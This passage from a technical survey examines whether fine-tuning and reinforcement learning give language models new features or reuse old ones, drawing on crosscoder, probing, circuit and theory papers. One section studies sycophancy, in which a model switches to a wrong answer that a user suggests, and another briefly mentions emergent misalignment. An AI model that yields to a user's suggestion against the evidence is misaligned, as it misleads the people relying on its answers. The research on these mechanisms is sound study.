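They checked for this in three ways. Linear probes could usually still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model, about as well as from the pretrained one. They also searched for neurons whose removal would help the model count a's again. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough, and accuracy on b's fell correspondingly. Finally, they retrained the fine-tuned models to count a's. The models recovered this ability within 100 to 1,000 steps if counting b's had been common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 steps if it had been rare. A comparison model pretrained to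 count b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and only managed it with a larger learning rate. Since 3,000 steps is not much less than 4,500, the probes and the removed neurons are better evidence for the case where counting b's had been rare.

The same researchers then trained language models on simple children's stories and tried to fine-tune away the ability to write a plot twist. They retrained these models to write twists and compared them with a control whose pretraining had included none. With the larger of two learning rates, the share of stories with a twist was:

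| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on stories without twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Same, with an added randomisation step | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The model in the top row had never stopped writing twists, so its quick recovery is weak evidence. The model in the middle row provides stronger evidence, because it initially wrote no more twists than the control but relearned them much faster.

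Two choices in these experiments made wrappers more likely. The fine-tuning learning rates were 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining, and the larger one sometimes did weaken the old ability. The planted shortcut also meant that a wrapper was enough for the fine-tuning task. When counting b's had been rare in pretraining and the shortcut failed on some fine-tuning examples, models trained with the larger learning rate learned to count b's. Fine-tuning seems to leave an old ability intact when a small addition to it reduces the error, and to make larger changes otherwise.

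### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

Jain and colleagues knew which abilities their models had started with. For a real language model, researchers need a method that searches for differences nobody has specified in advance. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic introduced one called the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once.

One runs the same text through the base model and a version fine-tuned for chat, and records both hidden states at the same layer. The crosscoder turns the pair into a single list of activities $f_j$, most of them zero. It then rewrites each hidden state as a sum over that list, with a separate set of directions for each model:

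$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Training makes both reconstructions accurate. If entry $j$ of the dictionary stands for something that only the chat model encodes, it is no help in reconstructing the base model's hidden state, and $d_j^{\text{base}}$ should shrink to nothing. One can therefore classify the entries by comparing the lengths of their two directions:

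$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

An entry counts as chat-only if $\Delta_j$ is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. An entry whose directions are equally long has a $\Delta_j$ of 0.5.

The early crosscoders found many chat-only entries, and it was natural to read them as concepts that fine-tuning had introduced. Minder and colleagues showed that most of them came from the penalty that keeps the activities sparse. The original crosscoder added this term to the training error:

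$$\lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

The penalty can erase a direction that is present but weak in the base model. For an entry with activity 1 and $\lambda = 0.4$, if the direction's true strength in one model is $c$, training sets its length $d$ to minimise $(c-d)^2 + 0.4d$. This gives $d = c-0.2$, or zero if $c$ is smaller than 0.2. A direction with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model therefore gets lengths of 0.8 and 0, and appears to exist only in the chat model.

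The penalty is also the same whether the crosscoder keeps a shared concept in one entry or splits it in two. A single entry with activity 1 and two directions of length 1 adds a penalty of $2\lambda$. A base-only entry and a chat-only entry that are active on the same text also add $2\lambda$ in total, and they reconstruct the hidden states equally well.

To correct this, Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a version of the TopK step that picks the largest activities across a whole batch of text. The rule doesn't directly penalise length, and splitting a shared concept now uses up two active entries instead of one. They trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 entries and about 100 active at a time:

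| Entries | Original penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

The count of 134 depends on the cut-off of 0.9, so it doesn't cover everything fine-tuning added. Minder and colleagues also measured how much of each entry's chat direction must be added to best explain the base model's hidden states. For an entry specific to the chat model, this amount should be close to zero. The 3,176 BatchTopK entries with the highest $\Delta_j$ passed this test more often than the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only entries.

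The surviving chat-only entries are easy to interpret. One is active when a user asks for harmful instructions, another when a user expresses a stereotype, and others when a user states something false or asks about the model's own feelings. To test whether the chat model uses these entries, Minder and colleagues fed the base model's hidden states into the chat model's later layers, which changed its predictions, and then added back the chat directions of selected entries. Adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 BatchTopK entries closed 50% of the gap in predictions over the first nine tokens of an answer, while adding the other half closed 6%. These entries therefore carry information that the chat model's later layers use.

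It is less clear that the chat-only entries are new features. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that has become active in new places. Some of their results point towards old concepts. In the original crosscoder, they found 109 pairs in which a chat-only entry and a base-only entry had nearly the same direction. In 60% of these pairs, the two entries were active mostly in different contexts, so the two models may encode the same concept in the same way but apply it to different text. Also, 40% of the BatchTopK chat-only entries are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. A base model is unlikely to do much at these markers, so even an old concept would look chat-specific there.

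Crosscoders can also miss changes, as the same researchers explain in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. An entry that both models share reduces two reconstruction errors at once, so an entry for only one model has to be unusually important to be included. In that work, a sparse autoencoder trained directly on the difference $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$ recovered 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder, and found many more chat-specific entries. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses the same bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares several designs on ten models with known, narrow fine-tuning. One BatchTopK crosscoder found an entry behind the trained behaviour in five of the models and another did so in four, while a design with entries reserved for differences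 found one in all ten. A short list of chat-only entries is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning changed little.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a related method to describe what fine-tuning changes in a model's calculations. It freezes the base model's MLPs and trains a sparse set of features alongside them, so that together they imitate the fine-tuned MLPs. Adding these features typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning on reasoning. This doesn't show whether fine-tuning built new features, because the added ones could represent new concepts, new uses of existing concepts, or both.

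### Can a dictionary for the old model detect a new feature?

Instead of training a dictionary on both models, one can take an existing dictionary for the starting model and watch how its features change during fine-tuning. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did this with a small Gemma 3 model. Separate copies learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, to solve school mathematics problems, to refuse harmful requests and to call software tools. Chopra compared each copy with the starting model by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. At the end of training the similarities were:

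| Task | Hidden states, layer 7 | Hidden states, layer 22 | Sparse features, layer 7 | Sparse features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence logic | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusals | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls (50 examples) | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The hidden states hardly changed direction, but the activities of the sparse features changed a great deal, especially in the late layer. To see how both can happen, suppose a hidden state is the sum of three parts at right angles to each other: a constant part of length 10, which the autoencoder subtracts, 1.1 of one feature, and 0.9 of another. A feature counts as active only above 1. If fine-tuning changes the feature amounts to 0.9 and 1.1, the cosine similarity of the hidden states is 0.9996, but the first feature switches off and the second switches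 on, so the similarity of the feature activities is 0. High similarity between hidden states therefore doesn't prove that fine-tuning changed nothing important, and low similarity between sparse features may reflect many small changes that cross a threshold.

To identify which features switched, Chopra also pushed the starting model's hidden states along each of the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved them, and recorded which features turned on or off. Some of these features had no obvious connection to the task. The results show how a push in each direction changes the dictionary's readings, but the switches in the fine-tuned model itself may be different. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures the effect of further fine-tuning and cannot show what changed between the base model and the chat model.

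A fixed dictionary has no entry that would identify a new feature, though the feature can change the dictionary's readings. Chopra's dictionaries contain between 16,384 and 262,144 directions in a space of 1,152 dimensions, so some combination of old directions will almost certainly match any new one. For example, if a dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and fine-tuning adds a property along (1, 1), both old features will appear more active. If too few old features can be active at once to match the new direction, the unmatched part goes into the reconstruction error, which has no label.

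Attempts to study fine-tuned models with a base model's dictionary have had mixed results. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* cites work at OpenAI that used this method to detect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. But when the post's own researchers used a base dictionary to look for chat-specific features in Gemma 2 2B, they couldn't interpret what they found, whereas a dictionary fitted to the chat model gave clear results. They suggest several possible reasons, including the chat markers and too small a dictionary, so the failure doesn't prove that the features were new.

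A more direct test would label new text for a property that a dictionary finds in the fine-tuned model, then fit the same kind of simple probe to both models. If the probe works equally well on the base model, the property was already decodable there, and fine-tuning changed how the model uses it.

### Heads that follow misleading cues

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) followed one mechanism through the stages of fine-tuning. A language model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly will often switch to a wrong option if the user adds "I think the answer is B." One common explanation is that human raters prefer agreement, so training on their preferences teaches models to agree. If so, a base model should lack the mechanism.

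An attention layer divides its work among several heads. Gupta and colleagues looked for the heads through which four kinds of misleading cue change a model's answers: a suggested answer, a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an example with the wrong label. For each head, they replaced its output with the one it produced on the same question without the cue. In three models, doing this to eight heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the answers the cues had changed, while doing it to random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In a fourth model, Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

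They then copied weights for these heads, which determine which tokens a head attends to and what it writes, from the base model into the chat model. If fine-tuning had made the chat model follow cues by changing these weights, copying the base model's weights should have made it more resistant to cues, but its behaviour hardly changed. Copying early layers from a fine-tuned model into the base model did make the base model follow cues more, so copied weights can change this behaviour.

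Base models may have looked more resistant to cues than fine-tuned models in earlier comparisons because researchers tested them in chat format. Four of the six base models that Gupta and colleagues tested rarely answered correctly in that format, so there were few correct answers for a cue to change. In plain text, base models often followed cues, and fine-tuning significantly reduced this tendency in four of the six.

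Very little training brought out the behaviour in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. The resulting model followed cues at least as often as one fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Resetting the same eight heads undid 54% to 73% of the switched answers. Even without training, placing eight ordinary chat exchanges before the question raised the rate of cue-following from 22% to 69% on one set of questions. Gupta and colleagues also tried the same texts without chat roles. On questions that the model could answer with either version, it followed 46% of the cues after the chat exchanges and none after the texts without roles.

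Later training strengthened the effect. Two public series of models, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, include checkpoints from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The cue had a larger effect after this stage in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out whether changes in attention were responsible, Gupta and colleagues ran one checkpoint with the attention patterns that the other had produced on the same prompt, in six middle layers. If $\Delta p$ is how much a cue raises the probability of the wrong option, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

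$$M = \frac{\Delta p_{\text{swapped}} - \Delta p_{\text{own}}}{\Delta p_{\text{other}} - \Delta p_{\text{own}}}$$

For suggested answers, $M$ was between 0.61 and 0.73 in both directions and both series. If a cue raised the probability by 0.30 in one checkpoint and 0.40 in the other, a swap with $M = 0.7$ would increase the weaker effect to 0.37.

Gupta and colleagues had set pass marks for many of their tests in advance, and they list thirteen that they missed. Several of these bear on the main claims:

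| Test | Mark set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention swap in Tulu, first controls | The six middle layers move more than twice as much as any control set | Two control sets moved 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Attention swap with two new kinds of cue, first run | Both control sets stay below 0.3 | One control set in Tulu reached 0.47 |
| Changing attention to the cue at three key heads only | At least 0.6 | 0.36 and 0.37 in OLMo, nothing in Tulu |
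| Increasing the middle layers' attention to the cue in base models | The effect grows at every step, and more than in other layers | Passed in Tulu's base model, not in OLMo's |
| Resetting heads when a user challenges a correct answer | At least half of the retractions reversed | 75% in Gemma, 44% in Llama |

The first controls may have failed because both control sets in the top row included layer 17, which is part of the mechanism: it contains the most important head for writing the cued answer. The researchers noticed this only afterwards. They then drew 20 new random sets for each series that avoided the layers involved, and none of them moved as much as 0.3. This makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of the attention patterns would have had the same effect, but the change isn't confined to the six layers they first chose.

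The evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice questions and supports reuse of a mechanism rather than a single feature. Copying a few weights cannot show that fine-tuning left the rest of the model unchanged, and Gupta and colleagues claim only that fine-tuning didn't build the circuit they identified.

### A direction that only the reasoning model uses

Fine-tuned reasoning models often stop partway through a problem, write "Wait" and try another approach. Base models rarely backtrack like this, so backtracking is a good candidate for something that fine-tuning adds. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek fine-tuned for reasoning.

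They collected written reasoning on 300 problems, and another language model marked where the text backtracked. They then ran the text through the original base model and recorded its hidden states at layer 10, shortly before each of these points. Subtracting the average over all the text gave a direction:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{backtracking follows}) - \text{mean}(h)$$

Ward and colleagues found that adding $v$ to the reasoning model's hidden states made the model write "Wait" and "Hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model did not. They then used the same procedure to compute a direction from the reasoning model's own hidden states. This direction was similar to $v$, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and also had no effect on the base model.

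The direction is barely aligned with the vector the model uses to score "Wait" as its next token, so it doesn't work by simply raising that word's score. Directions for other parts of reasoning, such as restating the problem, had much weaker effects. Adding random noise also made the model write "Wait" somewhat more often, so it may backtrack partly in response to any disturbance.

The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, far above the 0.02 or so for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, but this is to be expected because the researchers computed both from the same text and fine-tuning changes most hidden states only a little. It is more surprising that one direction has such different effects in the two models. The base model's activations contain information that the reasoning model's later layers can turn into backtracking but the base model's own later layers cannot.

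Nobody knows what this information is. Ward and colleagues tested whether the direction represents uncertainty, but got no clear result. The direction is also a poor probe for backtracking, because it is active in most text and the model sometimes backtracks without it. They suggest that it is one of several signals, and describe their result as an existence proof from a single reasoning model. The result shows that fine-tuning can give a new effect to a direction already in the base model, but not how much of the reasoning model's ability arose this way.

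### Good solutions close to the pretrained weights

If the base model already has most of what a task needs, a small change to its weights should often be enough to improve it. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this by changing the weights at random. They added noise to every weight of a model and checked whether its score on a task improved. If $\theta$ is the list of weights, $s$ the score and $\epsilon$ the noise, the density of good solutions is

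$$\delta(m) = P\big(s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\big)$$

or the chance that a random change raises the score by at least $m$. In the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, this chance rose steadily with size. Most of the improved models were specialists, better at one task and often worse at others.

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. They tried up to 5,000 random changes, kept the 50 best resulting models and combined their answers by vote. With the same training computation, this method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. Choosing one model out of 5,000 uses only about 12 bits of information about the task ($\log_2 5{,}000 \approx 12.3$). That is far too little to specify a complicated new feature, so these gains must come almost entirely from what the model already had.

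However, the gains may be less impressive than they sound. Gan and Isola found that they came partly from better answer formatting, as did the gains from some of the standard methods. Voting among 50 models takes 50 times as much computation per answer. The models in their size comparison had also been instruction-tuned, so not all the abilities found near their weights come from pretraining.

Gan and Isola tested what pretraining contributes in a miniature version of the experiment. They trained a small network to continue curves and then tested it on a straight line. Random changes to an untrained network produced nothing useful. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, random changes produced many different continuations, some of them close to the right one. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, and random changes couldn't improve it. The method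 therefore depends on pretraining varied enough to include something like the new task.

### When fine-tuning damages a useful feature

Changing the weights can also make a good feature worse. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compares fine-tuning the whole network with training only a new last layer on frozen features. Fine-tuning did better on data like the training data but could do worse on data that differed a lot from it, even though it can adjust every weight that the other method can.

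A network with a single feature shows why. Let the feature be $z = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ and the output $\hat y = vz$. Suppose the correct answer for the new task is $x_1 + x_2$, and pretraining has already found the ideal feature, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The new last layer starts at $v = 0.2$, and in all the fine-tuning data $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$.

If only $v$ can change, it rises to 1, and the network also gives the correct answer, 1, for the unfamiliar input $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$. If all the weights can change, $v$ and $b_1$ grow together until their product is 1. Gradient descent with small steps keeps $b_1^2 - v^2$ at its starting value of 0.96, which gives $b_1 \approx 1.26$ and $v \approx 0.79$. The weight $b_2$ stays at 1 because $x_2$ is always 0 in the training data, so $b_2$ receives no gradient. The network now gets the training examples right, but it outputs 0.79 on the unfamiliar input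 because fine-tuning strengthened only the part of the feature that the data covered.

The damage happens because the last layer starts with the wrong weights and the feature changes to compensate. The paper therefore recommends training the last layer first, then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, this makes the error zero before fine-tuning begins, so the feature doesn't change. In experiments with real networks, this order improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

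A fine-tuned model that handles an unfamiliar case badly may thus have started from a base model whose features covered it.

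## Can fine-tuning supply a feature or a step that the base model lacks?

No public text lists the states where a particular small shop has warehouses, so a base model that has to add sales tax to the shop's orders lacks that information. Fine-tuning has to supply it, usually from far fewer examples than pretraining had. In an idealised network, fine-tuning can add a missing piece quite easily. In language models, whether it can do so depends on whether the piece is a fact, a way of combining facts, or a longer procedure, and researchers still disagree about whether it can supply longer procedures.

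### One new feature among many old ones

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, analyse a network that has to learn exactly one new feature. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the correct answer is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{m+1}\sigma(w_i^*\cdot x), \qquad \sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$$

Each $w_i^*$ is a direction, and each term measures how far the input lies along it, with negative values set to zero. Pretraining has already found $m$ of the directions. The network has $m+1$ hidden units and computes

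$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m+1} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

The first $m$ units point in the right directions. The last unit is left over from pretraining. Its weight vector is tiny and points in a random direction, so it must rotate to align with $w_{m+1}^*$.

Fine-tuning acts on all the hidden units, but only the unused one moves much. This is because Boursier and Flammarion let the output weights $a_i$ learn so much faster than the hidden weights that the $a_i$ are always the best possible ones for the current hidden units. If the unused unit's hidden weight vector has a small length $\alpha$, the unit needs an output weight on the order of $1/\alpha$ to contribute to the answer. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient on the hidden weights by the output weight, so they move about $1/\alpha$ times as fast as those of a pretrained unit of length 1. Because the unused unit's weight vector is so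 short, the same movement also turns it through an angle about $1/\alpha$ times as large. Together, the two effects make the unused unit turn on the order of $1/\alpha^2$ times as fast as the pretrained one. With $\alpha = 0.01$, that is a factor of about 10,000, so the old features have hardly changed by the time the new one is in place.

The unit turns towards the missing direction because the old units' remaining error pulls it more strongly that way than towards any mixture of the old directions. It starts slowly because the old units' output weights at first make up for part of the missing term.

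Once the old directions are in place, the main unknown is a single direction, which consists of $d$ numbers. Boursier and Flammarion prove that a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough to find it, however many features the network already has. Learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of $md$ examples. Their experiment used $m = 20$, $d = 500$ and 4,000 examples. That is eight examples for each number in the new direction, but too few to determine all 10,500 numbers in the hidden layer.

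The proof needs strong assumptions. Pretraining must have found the old directions exactly, all the directions must be at right angles to one another, and the unused unit's weights must be vanishingly small. The number of inputs must be at least on the order of $m^2$, or the unit may start where it will settle on a wrong direction. The missing feature is also an easy one that correlates with the answer on its own (a leap of 1 in staircase theory), so the result doesn't cover a missing parity.

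The experiment, which relaxed some of these assumptions, also tested training the output weights first. This only delayed the damage to the old features, because the output weights adapted to a network without the new feature, and when they had to change later, the old features changed with them. Ordinary fine-tuning with one learning rate damaged the old features from the start. Both methods brought the training error almost to zero but did worse on new examples than the method with fast output weights. A penalty for moving the hidden weights away from their pretrained values also worked well.

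### Starting weights and the price of a new feature

Whether fine-tuning reuses old features or learns new ones can depend on a choice engineers make before pretraining. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) derive this result for diagonal linear networks in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. In these networks, each input has its own hidden unit. The network multiplies input $j$ by a hidden weight and an output weight, and the product of the two weights is the coefficient $\beta_j$. (A second pathway allows negative coefficients.) Learning a new feature here means giving weight to an input that pretraining ignored.

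With fewer examples than inputs, many sets of coefficients fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. Anguita and colleagues prove that gradient descent with very small steps ends at the set with the lowest total cost $\sum_j q(\beta_j)$, where

$$q(\beta_j) = \frac{s_j}{4}\Big(1-\sqrt{1+u_j^2}+u_j\,\text{arcsinh}\,u_j\Big), \qquad u_j = \frac{2\beta_j}{s_j}$$

$$s_j = 2c\,(1+\lambda)\Big(1+\sqrt{1+(\beta_j^{\text{pre}}/c)^2}\Big)+\gamma^2$$

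The larger $s_j$ is, the less it costs to use input $j$. An input that mattered in pretraining has a large coefficient $\beta_j^{\text{pre}}$, so it is cheap. The other quantities describe the starting weights: $c$ is their overall size before pretraining, $\lambda$ is negative if the first layer starts smaller than the second, and $\gamma$ is the value to which one resets the output weights before fine-tuning. With $\gamma=0$, the cost of a coefficient of 1 comes to:

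| Starting weights | Input that pretraining used ($\beta^{\text{pre}}=1$) | Input that pretraining ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Small, layers equal ($c=0.001$, $\lambda=0$) | 0.23 | 2.95 |
| Small, first layer much smaller ($c=0.001$, $\lambda=-0.999$) | 3.30 | 6.41 |
| Large, layers equal ($c=10$, $\lambda=0$) | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |

In the top row, the penalty for a new feature is about 13 times that for an old one, so the network will reuse old features wherever they fit the data. In the middle row, the penalty for a new feature is only about twice as large, and the penalty grows almost in proportion to the coefficient, which favours solutions that use few features. In the bottom row, pretraining makes no difference. Anguita and colleagues prove that no choice of starting weights maximizes both the preference for old features and the preference for few features. The best compromise depends on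 how much the two tasks have in common.

They also tested the idea on ResNets, which are neither diagonal nor linear. They pretrained each network on 98 of the 100 classes in a dataset of small photographs and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for fifty random splits. Networks whose early layers started with smaller weights did better after fine-tuning, as the theory predicts, though not every setting came out in the predicted order. So if one model learns no new features in fine-tuning, another with different starting weights still might.

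### Teaching a model new facts

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of disease signs. For example, ataxia (poor coordination of movement) has the code HP:0001251. The codes are arbitrary, as *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) notes, so a model can't work one out from the name.

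Before training, the model gave the right code for 22 of 800 terms, or 2.8%. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi then trained low-rank adapters on all 800, with five wordings of each fact. Over 20 passes, the model gave the right code at least once for 71.9% of the terms.

To find facts the model might already hold weakly, they also asked it for each code 50 times before training, with random sampling, and called a fact latent if at least one answer was right. Latent facts took 2.9 passes to learn on average, and the others took 11.4. By the end, the model had learned 98.4% of the latent facts and 69.7% of the rest. Part of this gap could arise because latent facts are also more common in medical writing. When they controlled for several measures of how common each term was, the model still learned latent facts at about 2.6 times the rate of the others, averaged over all of training.

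The model could therefore also learn most of the facts it never got right in 50 samples, but more slowly. Some of these facts may still have been latent, since a model that gets a fact right in 1% of samples has a 61% chance of never getting it right in 50.

A second experiment tested facts that the model never saw in fine-tuning. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a similar catalogue for what genes do, and withheld another 400. The model had got 379 of the withheld terms wrong beforehand. It got only 5.8% of these right at any stage of training, and latent facts were more likely to be among them. The 400 training pairs contain no information about the withheld codes, because the codes are arbitrary. The few successes are therefore better explained by practice at giving codes, which elicited some weakly stored ones, than by learning. The model also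 lost some codes that it had known before training, mostly ones outside the training set, though there were only 43 such codes to test.

### Facts that a model recalls but doesn't combine

In these tests, the code is the final answer. A newly learned fact could serve as an intermediate feature only if it were available inside the network while the network computes something else.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tests this with invented facts. For example, one training document might say that Mara Voss is married to Ilan Reed, and another that Ilan Reed was born in Tarn. The model is then asked where Mara Voss's spouse was born. No document mentions both Mara Voss and Tarn, so the model can't have memorised a direct link between them. The experimenters fine-tuned several models this way, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o. The training data also included two-step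 questions with direct answers about other invented people, so the models had practised this kind of question.

All the models answered the one-step questions well. They also did well on the two-step questions when they could write out their reasoning, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Fine-tuning had supplied both facts, but the models couldn't combine them without writing out the intermediate step.

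The models could, however, combine two invented facts that appeared together in one training document or in the prompt, and they could combine an invented fact with a real one from pretraining. So they were able to take two steps internally, but failed to combine two facts that fine-tuning had taught separately. The timing problem that Biran and colleagues found with real facts may explain this failure, but the experiment with invented facts doesn't test for it.

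This suggests that a model fine-tuned on one document about the shop's warehouses and another about tax rates may recite both and still get the tax on an order wrong, unless it can write down the state first or has seen the two kinds of information together.

### What repeated sampling can measure

A longer procedure, such as the solution of a mathematical problem, has too many steps to check in this way. Researchers instead often compare how many problems the base model and the fine-tuned model can solve if they are allowed many attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a single sample solves a particular problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ does is

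$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time can seem unable to solve it when tested once, but it has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts and is almost certain to do so in 1,024.

Yue and colleagues (2025) used this measure to argue that reinforcement learning mainly reweights solutions the base model can already produce. According to the summary in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), models trained by reinforcement learning did much better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models often caught up as the number of attempts grew. On this view, training makes the base model's occasional successes reliable and adds few solutions that the base model could not produce.

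There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Many reinforcement-learning methods reward good answers but penalise the model for moving far from its starting probabilities. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give the ideal result of such training. If $p_0(y\mid x)$ is the starting probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible new probabilities are

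$$q(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $\beta = 0.2$, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^5 \approx 148$. An answer that started at 1% rises to about 60%. One that started at one in a million rises to only 0.015%.

But the formula treats each prompt separately, while a network uses the same parameters for all of them. So training that strengthens a step on easy problems can also make it appear in harder ones, where the base model would almost never have produced it. Li and Liu also point out that supervised fine-tuning can do more than bring out existing abilities, because the examples may contain solutions that the model would almost never have found.

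Pass@k measures a model's outputs, not its features. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing succeeds at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time, whatever the network encodes. A model may also encode "Texas" clearly and still get every sampled answer wrong. And a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so it makes little sense to say that it can never produce a solution. If none of 1,024 samples is right, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Li and Liu therefore use "accessible support" to mean what a model can practically produce within a given budget. They call training "elicitation" if it raises probabilities within that range and "creation" if it extends the range.

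### Gains that were already within reach

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined a model's activations as well as its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with reinforcement learning and saved 13 checkpoints. They fitted a single sparse autoencoder to the activations of all the checkpoints, so that its dictionary could include features that appear only later in training.

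They found small changes, concentrated in the last layers. The features that became more active responded to arithmetic operators, to breaks between steps and to the marks around formulas. Those that became less active responded to the things and units in the problem or to connecting phrases. To see how far such changes could explain the better scores, Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model's hidden states. They scored the answers with and without regard to the answer format that the reward required:

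| Model | Right answer in the required format | Right answer in any format | Uses the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before training, with directions added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Most of the apparent gain in the left column comes from the format. The differences in the middle column are within the margin of error. Adding the directions reproduced all of the gain in this table, although the figure in the paper's summary is about 80%.

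A test by Du and colleagues on another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, bears directly on the claim by Yue and colleagues. They took 29 school mathematics problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model. It solved 91% of the problems within 16 attempts and all 29 within 64.

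However, the base model's samples were right 23.5% of the time on average, so the test couldn't have revealed much about very rare solutions. Longer training also improved more than the format. After 2,000 further steps, the share of right answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

Du and colleagues also found a group of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them cut its accuracy on school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features made almost no difference. But boosting the arithmetic features in the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from training, much as adding the backtracking direction to a base model failed to make it backtrack. The trained model kept the arithmetic features active while it wrote a solution, whereas in the base model they faded. So the base model has the features, and training seems to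 change how long they stay active. The paper doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning can create an entirely new feature. It describes a synthetic test of this, with features known in advance, but reports no results.

### Shortcuts that training builds

Testing whether reinforcement learning can add a step that the base model lacks requires knowing exactly what the base model learned. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) therefore pretrained a transformer from scratch on an invented grammar with 20 symbols. In this grammar, an expansion replaces a symbol with a longer string, such as b → dff, and a contraction reverses the replacement. Pretraining used random chains of single expansions and contractions.

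In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model received a long string and had to contract it to one particular symbol, writing out each step. Its solution could be at most 256 tokens long. If the model applies one rule at a time, its solutions to the easiest problems fit within this limit. Each of the four harder levels adds one more step, so solutions that apply one rule at a time no longer fit. A program gave a reward of 1 if the solution had the right form and ended with the right symbol, but it didn't check whether the steps in between followed the rules.

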